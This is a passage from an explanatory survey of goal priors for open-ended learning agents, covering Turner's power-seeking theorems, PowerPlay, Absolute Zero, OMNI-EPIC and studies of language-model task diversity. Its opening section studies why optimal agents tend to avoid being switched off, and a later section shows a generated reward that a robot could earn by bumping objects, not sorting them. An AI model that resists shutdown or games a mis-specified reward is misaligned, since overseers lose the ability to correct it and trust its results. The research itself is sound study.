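What an agent learns in these experiments depends heavily on the prior, but one kind of behaviour depends on it much less. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, for example by avoiding being switched off.

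Suppose a robot can either switch itself off permanently or go to one of three rooms and stay there. Only its long-run average reward matters. The designer can assign the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Being off gets the highest reward in six of them, so staying on is better in the other 18. The counts would be the same for any four different numbers.

The proof takes each reward function that makes being off the best outcome and swaps the reward for being off with the reward for one of the rooms, which makes that room best. Each reward function that favours being off therefore has its own partner that favours the room, so at least as many reward functions favour the room. Turner and colleagues generalise this to any two actions where the options after one include a copy of the options after the other, with the states relabelled. Some of their results cover every discount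 γ but require quite exact symmetries, while others apply more widely but only concern long-run averages.

They also define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the highest reward it could achieve from there, averaged over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a permanent off state has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two draws.

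One of their examples is a moment in the video game Pac-Man when a ghost would kill the player for going left. Going left leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's usual score.

### What "most" means

Turner and colleagues state their result for priors as well as for individual reward functions. They take any prior and form every version of it that can be made by changing which states get which rewards. "Most" of these versions favour staying on if at least as many make it more likely to be optimal as make it less likely. The swapping argument doesn't depend on the probabilities in the original prior, so the result holds for any prior.

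Some priors still favour switching off. Suppose a prior gives a 97% chance that only being off is rewarded, and a 1% chance for each of the three rooms that only that room is rewarded. This prior has four versions, each with the 97% on a different outcome, and three of them favour staying on, as the theorem requires. But an optimal agent whose reward function is drawn from the original prior will switch itself off 97% of the time.

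The theorem does apply to a particular prior that treats all states alike, because rearranging the states leaves that prior unchanged. For example, if the four outcomes have independent rewards from the same continuous distribution, staying on is optimal three-quarters of the time. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses distributions with this symmetry to define a "random agent", then analyzes which choices such an agent is likely to make.

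A universal prior over programs doesn't have this symmetry, because it favours outcomes with short descriptions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count treats every version of a prior equally, although some may be more likely in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

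The theorem also covers only optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, where the agent can see the current state. The trained robots in the earlier experiments are not optimal, so the theorem doesn't establish how they would behave. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the argument to other ways of making decisions, provided that changing a parameter can redirect them from one outcome to another. For example, a rule might take a whole number from 1 to 6 and choose A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. The rule doesn't maximise anything, but five of its six settings lead to B. The extension doesn't cover a rule that always chooses A, because no setting can redirect it.

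### Does the count depend on how we describe the world?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that counts of this kind depend on how many states we use to describe each outcome. He imagines replacing the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent harmlessly counts sheep and can move freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

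Thorstad thinks this leaves two options. Either agents would enter Dreamland, which gives designers an easy way to make them harmless, or they would treat its states as much the same, in which case counting states was not a good guide to their behaviour. He has more sympathy for the second.

The objection leaves the proof intact but limits what we can infer from it. More reward functions favor Dreamland only if its states can have different rewards. If the prior always gives them the same reward, they count for no more than a single off state. So even when the theorem covers every prior over a given set of states, someone still has to decide which differences between states can matter to a goal.

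Thorstad also argues that we learn little about a particular agent from facts about rearranged rewards, because the agent pursues the rewards it actually has. This is right if we know the agent's reward function. If we don't, the count can still be useful, but only if we have reason to think the rearranged versions were about equally likely.

Some experiments suggest that random rewards can also produce cautious behaviour. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives an agent a main task and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue a set of other rewards. For example, a factory robot would be penalised for breaking a machine because it could no longer do many of the things it could do before. In small grid worlds, the penalty led agents to avoid irreversible side effects while still completing their tasks, even when the other rewards were random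 and contained no information about what the designer wanted.

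## How can an agent search the space of all computable tasks?

If a task can be any program, drawing tasks at random mostly wastes effort, because many programs crash or never finish, and many others define tasks that the agent can already do or cannot learn. *POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) proposed searching for a task and a way to solve it at the same time. Since 2025, several systems have instead used a language model to write tasks as computer code, which they then check with an interpreter (the software that runs code).

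### PowerPlay

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber starts with a problem solver, such as a neural network, that may not be able to do anything useful yet. PowerPlay improves it by repeating four steps:

1. Generate a candidate program and give it a limited time to run.
2. Let the candidate write a new task and a modified copy of the current solver.
3. Let it try to show that the current solver fails the new task, and that the modified solver succeeds at this task and at every task accepted earlier.
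4. If it shows this, keep the task and the modified solver. Otherwise, try another candidate.

Schmidhuber argues in *Self-Delimiting Neural Networks* (2012) that the system should choose its own tasks, because human teachers generally don't know which tasks a solver can't yet do but could easily learn. He also argues that searching for tasks as well as solvers can make progress faster than searching for solvers alone, because the system can often choose a simple task whose solution is easy to find.

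No general test can tell whether a goal written in a universal language can be achieved. PowerPlay works without one because it accepts a task only together with a solver that has succeeded at it. It may still waste time on impossible tasks, and it will skip a solvable task if it doesn't find a solution in time.

For an agent that acts in a world, a PowerPlay task has four parts:

- I is a pattern that tells the solver which task it faces.
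- J is a program that reads the record of what happened and determines whether the solver succeeded.
- t is the maximum number of steps.
- n is a limit on the size of the solver, which must be shorter than n bits.

For the household robot, J might check that the room is warmer at the end of the record than at the start, and the limit t might be 5,000 steps. If J can be any program, the tasks cover every computable pass-or-fail test of the record. The same J with a limit of 4,000 steps is a different task, so doing something old faster can count as progress. Schmidhuber suggests requiring a minimum improvement to prevent an endless series of tiny speedups.

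Checking that the robot hasn't forgotten an old task is harder in a world that changes. If the window is open today, the robot may fail to warm the room even though it still has the skill. PowerPlay therefore feeds the modified solver the observations recorded when the robot warmed the room before, and checks that it responds with the same actions. In effect, the goal changes from warming the room to repeating the actions that once warmed it. Schmidhuber also describes a less strict version that tests the solver in the world several times.

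### Which tasks come first?

In the version of PowerPlay that Schmidhuber describes in most detail, each candidate program has a weight. One option is 2^(−L) for a program of L bits, as in the universal prior. The system sets a total time limit and gives each candidate a share equal to its weight. If no candidate succeeds, it doubles the limit and tries again. A candidate that needs τ steps to write its task, modify the solver and complete the demonstration can therefore finish once the total limit reaches about:

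2^L × τ

For a 20-bit candidate that needs 1,000 steps, this is about a billion steps. For a 25-bit candidate that needs 1,000 steps, it is about 34 billion, the same as for a 20-bit candidate that needs 32,000. Each extra bit increases the total as much as doubling the running time does, so the search favours tasks that are short to describe and quick to validate.

PowerPlay's search would reach every program in the language if it ran long enough, but it stops at the first success and starts again with the improved solver. The order in which it tries programs therefore matters more than it would in a random draw, where a task with a probability of one in a million still comes up occasionally. PowerPlay puts off a task for as long as it can find another that takes less computation, even if the difference is small.

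Schmidhuber lists this greed among PowerPlay's drawbacks, since a supply of easy tasks may keep the system from learning hard ones, at least temporarily. He expects the easy tasks to run out soon on general-purpose solvers. A solver that has learned to copy a few strings may be able to copy any string, so copying no longer counts as new. Limited storage also forces the solver to reuse code across tasks. This is a reasonable answer, but limited storage is a problem for hard tasks too, and Schmidhuber expects it to become more and more difficult to add new tasks without losing old ones.

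The order also depends on the programming language. In the earlier example, "keep the lamp green" took 4 bits in one language and 24 in another. If the rest of the candidate program is the same, PowerPlay would need about a million times as long to reach this goal in the second language. Schmidhuber points out that the slowdown from a program's weight does not grow with the size of the problem. For a 24-bit program, though, it is still a factor of about 17 million.

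Schmidhuber says that PowerPlay's behaviour depends on what its user supplies. The user chooses the reference computer, the class of permitted tasks, the class of solvers and the language for candidate programs. The user also sets the initial solver, the search method, the smallest improvement that counts and the starting weights, which can change as candidates succeed. Occasionally inserting a task from outside can push the system in a useful direction, because the skills it acquires make some later tasks easier to find than others.

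If the user leaves all these classes general, Schmidhuber sees few limits on what PowerPlay may do besides the limits of computability. He warns that a general version would keep inventing tasks that are hard to predict and could conflict with what people want, so he advises against running it on the internet with access to physical devices.

### The first experiments

*First Experiments with PowerPlay* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012) tested much narrower versions. In one experiment, a small neural network labels each point in a square as 0 or 1. If a candidate's first bit is 0, the task is to simplify the network while keeping all the labels it has learned. If the first bit is 1, the other bits pick out a point, and the task is to reverse the network's current label for it. The boundary between the two labels was roughly straight at first and became increasingly curved as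 the network learned more of these reversed labels.

The other experiment used a recurrent network with 80 computing neurons and 1,120 connections. The network moved a small window, sharp at the centre and coarser at the edges, over a photograph of Lugano. Each new task began with a set of numbers as input. If the current network did not halt on this input within the time allowed, the system randomly changed a few of the network's weights. The system accepted the task if the modified network halted and could still reproduce the results of all earlier tasks.

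When the modified network halted, the system saved its internal state as the result that later versions would have to match. The network had therefore already produced the required result, similar to hindsight relabelling. Recurrent networks are Turing complete in principle, but success always meant halting in the saved state, so the experiment used only a small part of the space of computable tasks.

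In one eight-hour run on an ordinary computer, the system accepted 340 tasks. Only 67 were new sequences of movements. The other 273 were compressions, in which the network did its old tasks with smaller weights or fewer uses of its connections. Srivastava and colleagues had given compression the shortest possible code, a single 0, and about half of the search time went on it. With an 11-bit code, each attempt at compression would have received about a thousandth as much time. This choice of code may therefore explain much of why so many of the accepted tasks were compressions.

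The acceptance rule favours skills that are small additions to existing ones. The system tried changing between one and fifteen weights at a time, but the changes that produced new skills involved only 2.9 weights on average. Changing fewer weights tends to affect fewer earlier tasks, so the system has less to recheck and can accept the new task sooner.

Srivastava and colleagues say their results were consistent over many runs, but they did not give the network any external tasks. The experiments are therefore evidence that the system can keep finding new tasks, but not that these tasks are useful practice for anything else. Schmidhuber accepts that one can design external tasks that the system's own practice does not help it learn, or even makes it learn more slowly.

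### A free generator with a fixed target

One way to make invented tasks useful is to judge them by what they teach. *Generative Teaching Networks* (Petroski Such, Rawal and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network that generates training data or environments for another network, the learner. In theory, this generator can produce any type of data or environment, much like the Darwin-complete encoding that Clune, a co-author, wanted. But researchers choose the target task, and they train the generator to make the learner better at it.

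The experiments covered only supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers. Their main practical use was to speed up comparisons between neural network designs. They did not test whether the generator could produce useful environments for an agent.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, train a single language model to write programming tasks and to solve them. Each task is based on a Python program p, an input i and the resulting output o = p(i). There are three types:

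- Deduction gives the solver the program and input, and asks for the output.
- Abduction gives it the program and output, and asks for an input that produces this output. Any such input is correct.
- Induction gives it some inputs and outputs with a short description, and asks for a program. The program must also work on examples that the solver hasn't seen.

Abduction alone can express a very large class of goals. If the program p tests an answer and the required output is True, the task is to find an answer that passes, as in the Python puzzles of Schuster and colleagues. In principle, p can be any computable pass-or-fail test of a single answer. Zhao and colleagues posed a logic puzzle about two unknown numbers in this form, and one of their trained models solved it.

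For abduction, the model proposes a program and an input, and the interpreter calculates the output. This guarantees that the task has a solution without the model having to search for one. For example, the model can write a program that multiplies two numbers and choose two large primes as the input. The solver then has to recover the primes from their product, which is much harder than multiplying them. But the model can't use this method to pose an open question, because it has to supply a solution first. It couldn't ask for a cycle that would refute the Collatz conjecture unless it already had one.

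The interpreter accepts a program if it runs without an error, returns something, uses no forbidden modules, and gives the same output when run twice. The forbidden modules include Python's tools for random numbers, dates and hashing. Python is universal, but these checks exclude programs whose results depend on chance, which Zhao and colleagues consider important for future versions.

To write a new deduction or abduction task, the model is given six of its earlier tasks, chosen at random, and asked for something different. The researchers supplied only one task at the start, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it. "Zero" refers to this stage of training. The models came from the Qwen and Llama families and had already learned from large amounts of text and code.

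Training on self-proposed tasks raised the average score of a Qwen model specialised in code from 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and mathematics tests. The best model in the comparison trained on problems collected by people scored 48.6, after using 57,000 examples. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though all the self-proposed tasks involved code. Larger models gained more, with overall improvements of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

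### How much does training the proposer add?

Zhao and colleagues then removed parts of the system, using a general Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives average test scores.

| Version | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any self-play | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Model not trained to propose tasks | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| No earlier tasks in the request | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
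| No induction tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |

The full system gained 7 points over the original model. Without training to propose better tasks, it still gained 5.6 points, or 80% as much. The model's existing tendencies, the request and the interpreter's checks were therefore enough to produce most of the gain. Removing the six earlier tasks from the request reduced the gain more than removing the proposer's training. Differences of a point or two might partly be chance, but the table doesn't show that the reward for proposing good tasks is the main source of improvement.

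The starting tasks also had some influence on what the model learned, even when the language, checks and rewards stayed the same. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues began with problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, instead of tasks the model had written. Coding scores were higher at first but levelled off at about the same point as before, while mathematics scores were lower.

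### Learnability as a selection rule

Zhao and colleagues reward the model for proposing tasks that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. It attempts each task eight times, and the proposer's reward is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed. The reward is zero if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail. If each attempt independently has a probability s of success, the expected reward is:

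(1 − s) − (1 − s)⁸

The expected reward is highest, at 0.65, when s is about 0.26, meaning that the model solves the task roughly a quarter of the time. It falls to about 0.5 for a task that the model solves half the time and 0.1 for one that it solves 90% of the time. The best difficulty depends on the formula. If the reward were s(1 − s), for example, tasks that the model solves half the time would be best.

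PowerPlay applies a stricter version of the same idea by accepting a task only if the old solver can't solve it and the new one can. Absolute Zero keeps every valid task for later use, even those with zero reward, but it rewards learnability, so training makes the model more likely to propose tasks like those with high rewards.

A rule of this kind seems impartial because it depends only on a task's difficulty, not its subject. It also adjusts as the model learns, because proposing a task the model has already mastered earns no reward, so the proposer has to find others.

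However, what counts as learnable depends on what the solver can already do. A task that the model solves once in a thousand attempts has an expected reward of about 0.007, roughly a ninetieth of the maximum. The model therefore has little incentive to explore a subject in which it almost always fails, even if it could learn the subject with practice. The learnability reward also doesn't distinguish between tasks of equal difficulty. Once the model can multiply seven-digit numbers, it would get the same reward for moving on to eight-digit numbers as for moving on to an equally difficult task of a completely different kind.

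Success rates are also an imperfect measure of learning. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1, 2 or 3, but scrambles its input so thoroughly that the solver can only guess which. The solver will be right about a quarter of the time, so the proposer earns almost the maximum reward, although the solver learns nothing general. Zhao and colleagues forbid Python's hashing module, which would make such programs easy to write, but the proposer could write its own scrambling code.

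MAGELLAN's rule, which favours goals where the agent's competence has recently changed, would be better at avoiding such a task. PowerPlay could accept it by memorising the answer for one input. Much of the first PowerPlay experiment involved this kind of memorisation, since the network had to learn an arbitrary label for one point after another.

### Do the proposed tasks become narrower?

A proposer could satisfy a learnability rule by producing endless variations of one kind of task. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by measuring how much each program's structure differed from the examples in the request, and how unusual its answers were. Both kinds of diversity increased during training, although neither was rewarded. Adding rewards for diversity did not significantly change performance.

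They did see signs of a possible collapse when they chose the examples from recent tasks rather than from the whole collection. In another variant, they asked the model to build new programs out of earlier ones, which should have made the tasks steadily harder, but the model often wrote a program that just returned the earlier one's result.

Measures of this sort can miss a lack of variety. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls this problem "Diversity Illusion" and identifies it as an important failure in self-play training. For example, two programs may look different and give different answers, but solving either mostly requires adding up a list of numbers. The paper's remedy compares tasks by the skills they require and penalises new tasks that resemble those stored in a memory. It represents these skills as code, so it may not work for subjects that are hard to formalise.

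*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) gives a general reason to expect the range of tasks to narrow. Without outside correction, a language model tends to produce outputs to which it already assigns high probability, so it will favour neat, familiar tasks over rare but demanding ones. The argument concerns subjects where no interpreter can check the answers. An interpreter would help to measure difficulty, but checking that a program runs does not make the model more likely to write unusual programs.

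In *Tool-R0* (2026), a model invents practice tasks that involve calling software tools. When asked in general terms for diverse tasks, the model produced only a small set of patterns. The system therefore draws a specification before each task that fixes the subject, the type of conversation, the number of tools available and the number of correct calls. The user sets the probability of each specification. To get more variety, the designers wrote part of the goal prior by hand.

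Self-play can collapse as well as narrow. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) varies both the rewards for the proposer and solver and a "data gate" that controls which proposed tasks enter training. The solver has to predict the output of a Python function. Without the gate, training collapsed irreversibly, whatever the rewards. When the solver's reward was not based on correct answers, giving the proposer access to them made the collapse faster.

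The main findings also held in a small artificial language with 15 operators and two integer variables. Its programs always finish and return a single integer, so the language is not universal. It was meant to remove the influence of the model's prior knowledge of Python. The collapse therefore doesn't seem to come from Python's greater expressive power or the model's familiarity with it.

### Where each system makes its choices

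The table below separates what each system could express in principle from what determines the tasks it actually uses.

| System | What is universal | What sets the odds | What decides acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's PowerPlay | Tasks, solvers and candidate programs, if the user restricts none of them | Program length and running time on the chosen computer | The old solver fails, and the new one succeeds at this task and all earlier ones |
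| Srivastava and colleagues' window experiment | The type of network, given enough neurons | The codes for tasks and random changes to a few weights | The network halts on a new input or becomes simpler, without losing earlier results |
| Petroski Such and colleagues' teaching networks | The generator, in theory | The generator's training | How well the learner does on a fixed target task |
| Zhao and colleagues' Absolute Zero | Python | The language model's earlier training, the examples it sees and the reward for learnability | The program runs, avoids forbidden modules and gives the same output twice |
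| *Survive or Collapse*, Python version | Python | The proposing model and its reward | The data gate, when it is on |

In PowerPlay, a designer can estimate from a candidate program's length and running time when the search will reach it. In Absolute Zero, the likelihood of each kind of task is harder to trace to anyone's decision. Zhao and colleagues report that their model proposed string puzzles, searches through lists of numbers and a calculation of a triangle's area, but they did not decide how common each should be. Those frequencies come largely from the text and code in the model's earlier training. OMNI-EPIC relies on the same source when it asks a language model for new environments.

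## What happens when the goal prior is learned from people?

Unlike Zhao and colleagues in Absolute Zero, some researchers set out to imitate human goals. They use human examples, or a model trained on human writing, to determine which of the endless goals that can be written in a programming language an agent is likely to encounter. They hope this gives a goal prior that favours worthwhile goals without anyone having to list them.

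### Ninety-eight games in a child's bedroom

In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to explore a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and other objects, and to make up a game to play there. The game had to be for one player, use only what was in the room and include a way of scoring. The researchers dropped duplicates, games that broke the rules, unclear descriptions and two games that were too complex to model, leaving 98 games.

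Participants mostly threw balls and stacked blocks. A few threw blocks, but nobody stacked balls. Some games were more unusual, such as throwing a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

Davidson and colleagues translated each game by hand into a language they built for the purpose. Every program describes patterns of play and how to score them, and it can also specify how to set up the room and when the game ends. An interpreter turns the program into a reward machine that scores a record of play. The language can therefore express infinitely many goals, but it is not universal.

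A game that gives a point for each ball thrown into a bin looks roughly like the program below, which is a simplified reconstruction rather than a listing from the paper.

```
1  (preference throw-to-bin
2    (exists (?b - ball ?h - bin)
3      (then
4        (once (agent_holds ?b))
5        (hold (and (not (agent_holds ?b)) (in_motion ?b)))
6        (once (and (not (in_motion ?b)) (in ?h ?b))))))
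7  (scoring (count throw-to-bin))
```

- Line 1 names a pattern of play, which the language calls a preference.
- Line 2 introduces a ball, ?b, and a bin, ?h. Any ball and any bin in the room will do.
- Line 3 means that the next three conditions must be true one after another.
- Line 4 is true at a moment when the player is holding the ball.
- Line 5 is true for as long as the ball is moving and the player is not holding it.
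- Line 6 is true at a moment when the ball is in the bin and has stopped moving.
- Line 7 makes the score the number of times the whole pattern occurs.

The program doesn't fully capture "throw", because a player who holds the ball just above the bin and lets go also gets a point. Davidson and colleagues accept that translating into programs probably loses some meaning, but they checked the programs against recordings of the participants playing. Of the 98 participants, 56 satisfied every part of their own program, and 86 satisfied at least one part.

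Lines 4 to 6 are the kind of building block that the games share. The 98 programs contain 126 different blocks, if blocks that differ only in the objects they mention count as the same. The five most common blocks account for 47.5% of all uses, and 63 blocks appear only once. A prior based on these games would therefore make a few patterns very likely and many others rare.

### Learning to recognise a human game

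To generate new games, Davidson and colleagues first needed a way to measure how human a program looks. Their fitness function describes a game g with 89 features, each between 0 and 1, and adds them up with learned weights:

f(g) = θ₁φ₁(g) + θ₂φ₂(g) + … + θ₈₉φ₈₉(g)

One feature is the share of a game's conditions that at least one participant satisfied while playing. A game that requires the desk to be inside a ball would score low on it.

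The weights come from comparing human games with damaged copies. A computer picks a random part of a game, deletes it and grows a random replacement that obeys the grammar. In the ball game, it might replace line 6 with a test of whether the player is crouching. The result is still a valid program, but it no longer makes much sense as a game. The researchers made 1,024 damaged copies of each game, 100,352 in all. Training then adjusts the weights to increase this quantity, where the sum runs over damaged games c:

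e^f(g) / (e^f(g) + Σ e^f(c))

If a human game and 1,024 damaged ones all had the same fitness, the quantity would be 1/1,025. It approaches 1 as the human game's fitness rises further above the others'.

The strongest sign of a human game was how closely its sequence of symbols resembled sequences in the other human games. The share of conditions that participants had satisfied also mattered a lot, as did whether the game used every object it introduced. Signs of a damaged game included redundant conditions and stages that shared no objects.

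The weights came from the participants' games, but the researchers chose the features being weighted. They also looked for damaged games that scored too well and added features to detect them.

A search algorithm called MAP-Elites then generates games, starting from random programs rather than from the participants' games. It sorts programs into 2,000 niches, based mainly on how many of their patterns resemble each of nine typical ones, such as certain kinds of throw or stacking blocks. At each step it changes a stored program at random, sometimes by combining it with another, and works out the new program's niche and fitness. It keeps the new program if the niche is empty or if the program is fitter than the one already there, which it then replaces.

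After about a tenth of the search, 95% of the niches were full. By the end, half of the 2,000 programs had a higher fitness than the median human game.

The participants' 98 games fall into only 47 of the niches. Since each niche holds one program, almost 98% of the programs in the finished collection are kinds of games that no participant invented. The participants influence which program fills a niche, but how often each kind of game appears depends on how the researchers defined the niches. With more niches for throwing and fewer for stacking, the same fitness function would produce a collection with more throwing games.

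### What people thought of the games

Davidson and colleagues asked 100 other people to rate 30 of the participants' games, 30 generated games from the same niches, and 30 from niches that no participant had used. The raters did not know which were which. The table shows average ratings from 1 to 5. For difficulty, 3 means about right.

| Measure | People's games | Generated, same niches | Generated, other niches |
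|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Fun to watch | 2.39 | 2.31 | 2.02 |
| Helpful for learning the environment | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.84 |
| Difficult | 2.58 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

The generated games from the same niches had no statistically significant difference from people's games on any of the seven measures. They were not just copies, since a recorded stretch of play that satisfied part of either game in a pair satisfied part of both only about 35% of the time on average. Generated games from other niches were harder to understand, less fun to play or watch, and less human-like than people's games.

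The gap may be larger than the table suggests, because the researchers removed the ten least fit games from the last group after noticing that they were much less fit than games in the other groups. But raters were not very good at recognising human work, and even the participants' games averaged only 2.81 for being human-like. This may be partly because raters read descriptions that GPT-4 had generated from all the programs, including the participants'.

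The games from unused niches may have done worse because the fitness function is less reliable far from the examples that trained it, or because people left those niches empty when they made poor games. One generated game combines throwing golf balls with placing blocks, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the two parts don't fit together. They also trained a version on 78 of the games, which did about as well in the regions of the 20 held-out games. The fitness function therefore does more than memorise its training games, although the held-out games came from the same bedroom and the same kind of participant.

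Within the collection, fitter games were more understandable, more fun and more human-like, but also less creative. Davidson and colleagues think the fitness function gives its highest scores to the most typical games. This is a natural result of scoring programs by how closely they resemble the ones people wrote, and it suggests that a designer who wants originality needs another source for it, such as the niches used here.

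### A language model's sense of what is interesting

Few researchers can collect and translate human goals for every new environment. *OMNI-EPIC* instead relies on what language models have already absorbed from human writing. The system starts with three short task descriptions written by the researchers, then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random task from an archive and retrieve the tasks most similar to it, including some that agents failed to learn.
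2. Ask a language model to read them and describe a new task that is both interesting and learnable.
3. Have a language model write the Python code for the simulated world, the reward, the end of the episode and a test of success. If the code fails to run, the model has up to five attempts to fix it.
4. Ask a language model to compare the new task with the most similar ones in the archive, and discard it if it isn't interestingly different.
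5. Train an agent on the task, starting from a policy that solved a similar one. If the agent fails, the language model can revise the task a limited number of times.
6. Add the task to the archive as a success or a failure.

The researchers call the judgement in steps 2 and 4 a model of interestingness. By "interesting" they mean worthwhile and sufficiently novel, but they give no formula for it. Earlier attempts to optimise such a formula led to pathological results. Measuring learnability alone doesn't help much, because an agent could spend forever learning to kick a ball into a goal from slightly different positions. The researchers are betting that a language model has learned what people find worthwhile, even though nobody can define it precisely.

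As in *InterEvolve*, the test of success is separate from the reward. If the task is to run forward, the test can check only how far the robot has gone. The reward might also encourage speed and a natural running motion, which makes the task easier to learn.

### Reading one of the generated tasks

A task called "Construction Site Cleanup" shows how the description and the program can differ. According to the description, a robot has to pick up five bricks, five metal scraps and five wooden planks, carry them one at a time to the correct bins, and return to where it started. The robot should avoid a bulldozer and an excavator that move around the site.

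The code gives 1 point for picking up an item, 10 for putting it in the right bin and 100 for finishing, and subtracts 1 for a collision. But it counts an item as picked up as soon as the robot touches it, and as placed when the item touches the correct bin. The bins are solid blocks, so items can't go inside them. The code also doesn't limit the robot to one item at a time.

The robot has six actions: do nothing, go forward, go backward, turn left, turn right and jump. It cannot pick anything up. It might still be able to earn every point by bumping into each item, pushing it against the right block and driving home. This would also pass the test of success, because the test uses the same record of which items have been placed.

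This task comes from a run in which no agents trained, so step 5 could not expose the problem. Still, it shows that a prior over descriptions of goals is not a prior over goals. The language model described a sensible human task but wrote a program that rewards something else. A person checking only the description would probably not notice.

### What the experiments found

Training an agent for every task takes a lot of compute, so in one of the two ways they ran *OMNI-EPIC*, a long run of 200 iterations, the researchers trained no agents and assumed that every task could be solved. The three starting tasks had no moving objects, but the generated ones had moving platforms, buttons, levers and obstacles. The tasks formed groups, such as kicking balls, delivering objects and crossing difficult terrain.

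They also did five shorter runs with training. In the one they describe in most detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the model of interestingness rejected one. The language model adapted its proposals to these results. After an agent learned to cross one bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the language model proposed a bridge with both. After an agent failed to get through terrain with obstacles, the language model proposed a similar course with fewer obstacles.

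The record of successes and failures is only as accurate as the generated tests. When 50 people judged whether agents had completed their tasks, they agreed with the tests 72.7% of the time. Later proposals may therefore build on some tasks that were recorded as solved but weren't.

To find out what each part contributes, the researchers removed either the archive or all requests for interesting tasks. They mapped the tasks from every version together, divided the map into cells, and counted the cells each version filled. The full system filled significantly more than either reduced version, but the researchers ran each version only three times. If two versions were equally good, all three runs of the first would still beat all three runs of the second by chance in one comparison out of 20.

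The full system also did better on a measure of progress across five runs of each version. This measure counts tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, that an agent eventually solves, and that a language model judges to be interesting. The last requirement favours the full system, which already uses a language model to discard uninteresting tasks, so the comparison is less convincing. The map is better evidence for the model of interestingness because it doesn't require a language model to judge the tasks.

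The researchers claim that the system could in principle create any task that can be simulated, because it writes Python. In practice, they used one physics simulator, PyBullet, and the robot with six actions. They acknowledge that the system is not yet Darwin complete and would need permission to modify simulators or write new ones to become so.

### How varied are a language model's proposals?

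A language model that can write any Python program may still propose only a few kinds of task. Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of this for goals in *Mind the Gap*. They gave 176 people a list of objects in a living room and asked them to make up at least three ways to pass the time with the objects, each with a goal and a scoring system. They gave GPT-4o the same request. In one version, they also gave it each participant's values and thinking style to see whether its goals would be more like the participants' goals.

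| Share of tasks | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with a person's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxing or household activities | 32% | 3% | 5% |
| Music | 1% | 13% | 11% |
| For more than one player, when another person was in the room | 58% | 29% | 24% |

With the profiles, 74% of the model's tasks were mental or artistic. Raters found the model's tasks less physically and more mentally demanding than people's tasks. People who valued openness to change tended to invent more novel and enjoyable tasks, but telling the model about a person's values did not reproduce this pattern.

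Raters also judged the model's tasks to be more novel and more fun. The comparison was slightly uneven, because it used all the tasks people wrote but only the first task the model wrote for each profile. But if the result is right, a filter that keeps fun and novel tasks would probably worsen the model's bias, because it would discard the ordinary household activities that people often chose.

Lu and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, which is an old model by now. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested many more models, but on open-ended requests in general rather than goals. They had each model answer each of 100 requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", 50 times. They compared the answers using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get a similarity close to 1.

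In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to write a motto for a page about success and wealth, two models from the same company gave exactly the same answer. If the same pattern holds for proposing tasks, using several language models may add less variety than a designer would expect.

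*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these numbers exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues report similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated requests, which they describe as a guide to the scale rather than a proper baseline. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical similarity of about 0.7 between answers with different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief.

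Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. In one of the original experiments, which used a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of all pairs of answers were above that threshold. Some convergence remains after the correction, but much of the apparent repetition came from answering the same question.

Counting ideas gives a clearer picture than measuring similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 recent models and had another language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. The rest included sculptors, pickpockets, fires and trains, and many comparisons were very rare. The bedroom games showed a similar pattern, with a few very common choices and a long tail. The tail in the metaphors comes partly from five models that often gave several metaphors in one answer. Among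 answers that gave only one, 85.1% used a river.

Neither paper has a human comparison, so it is hard to say whether people would write more varied answers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of the ones they received.

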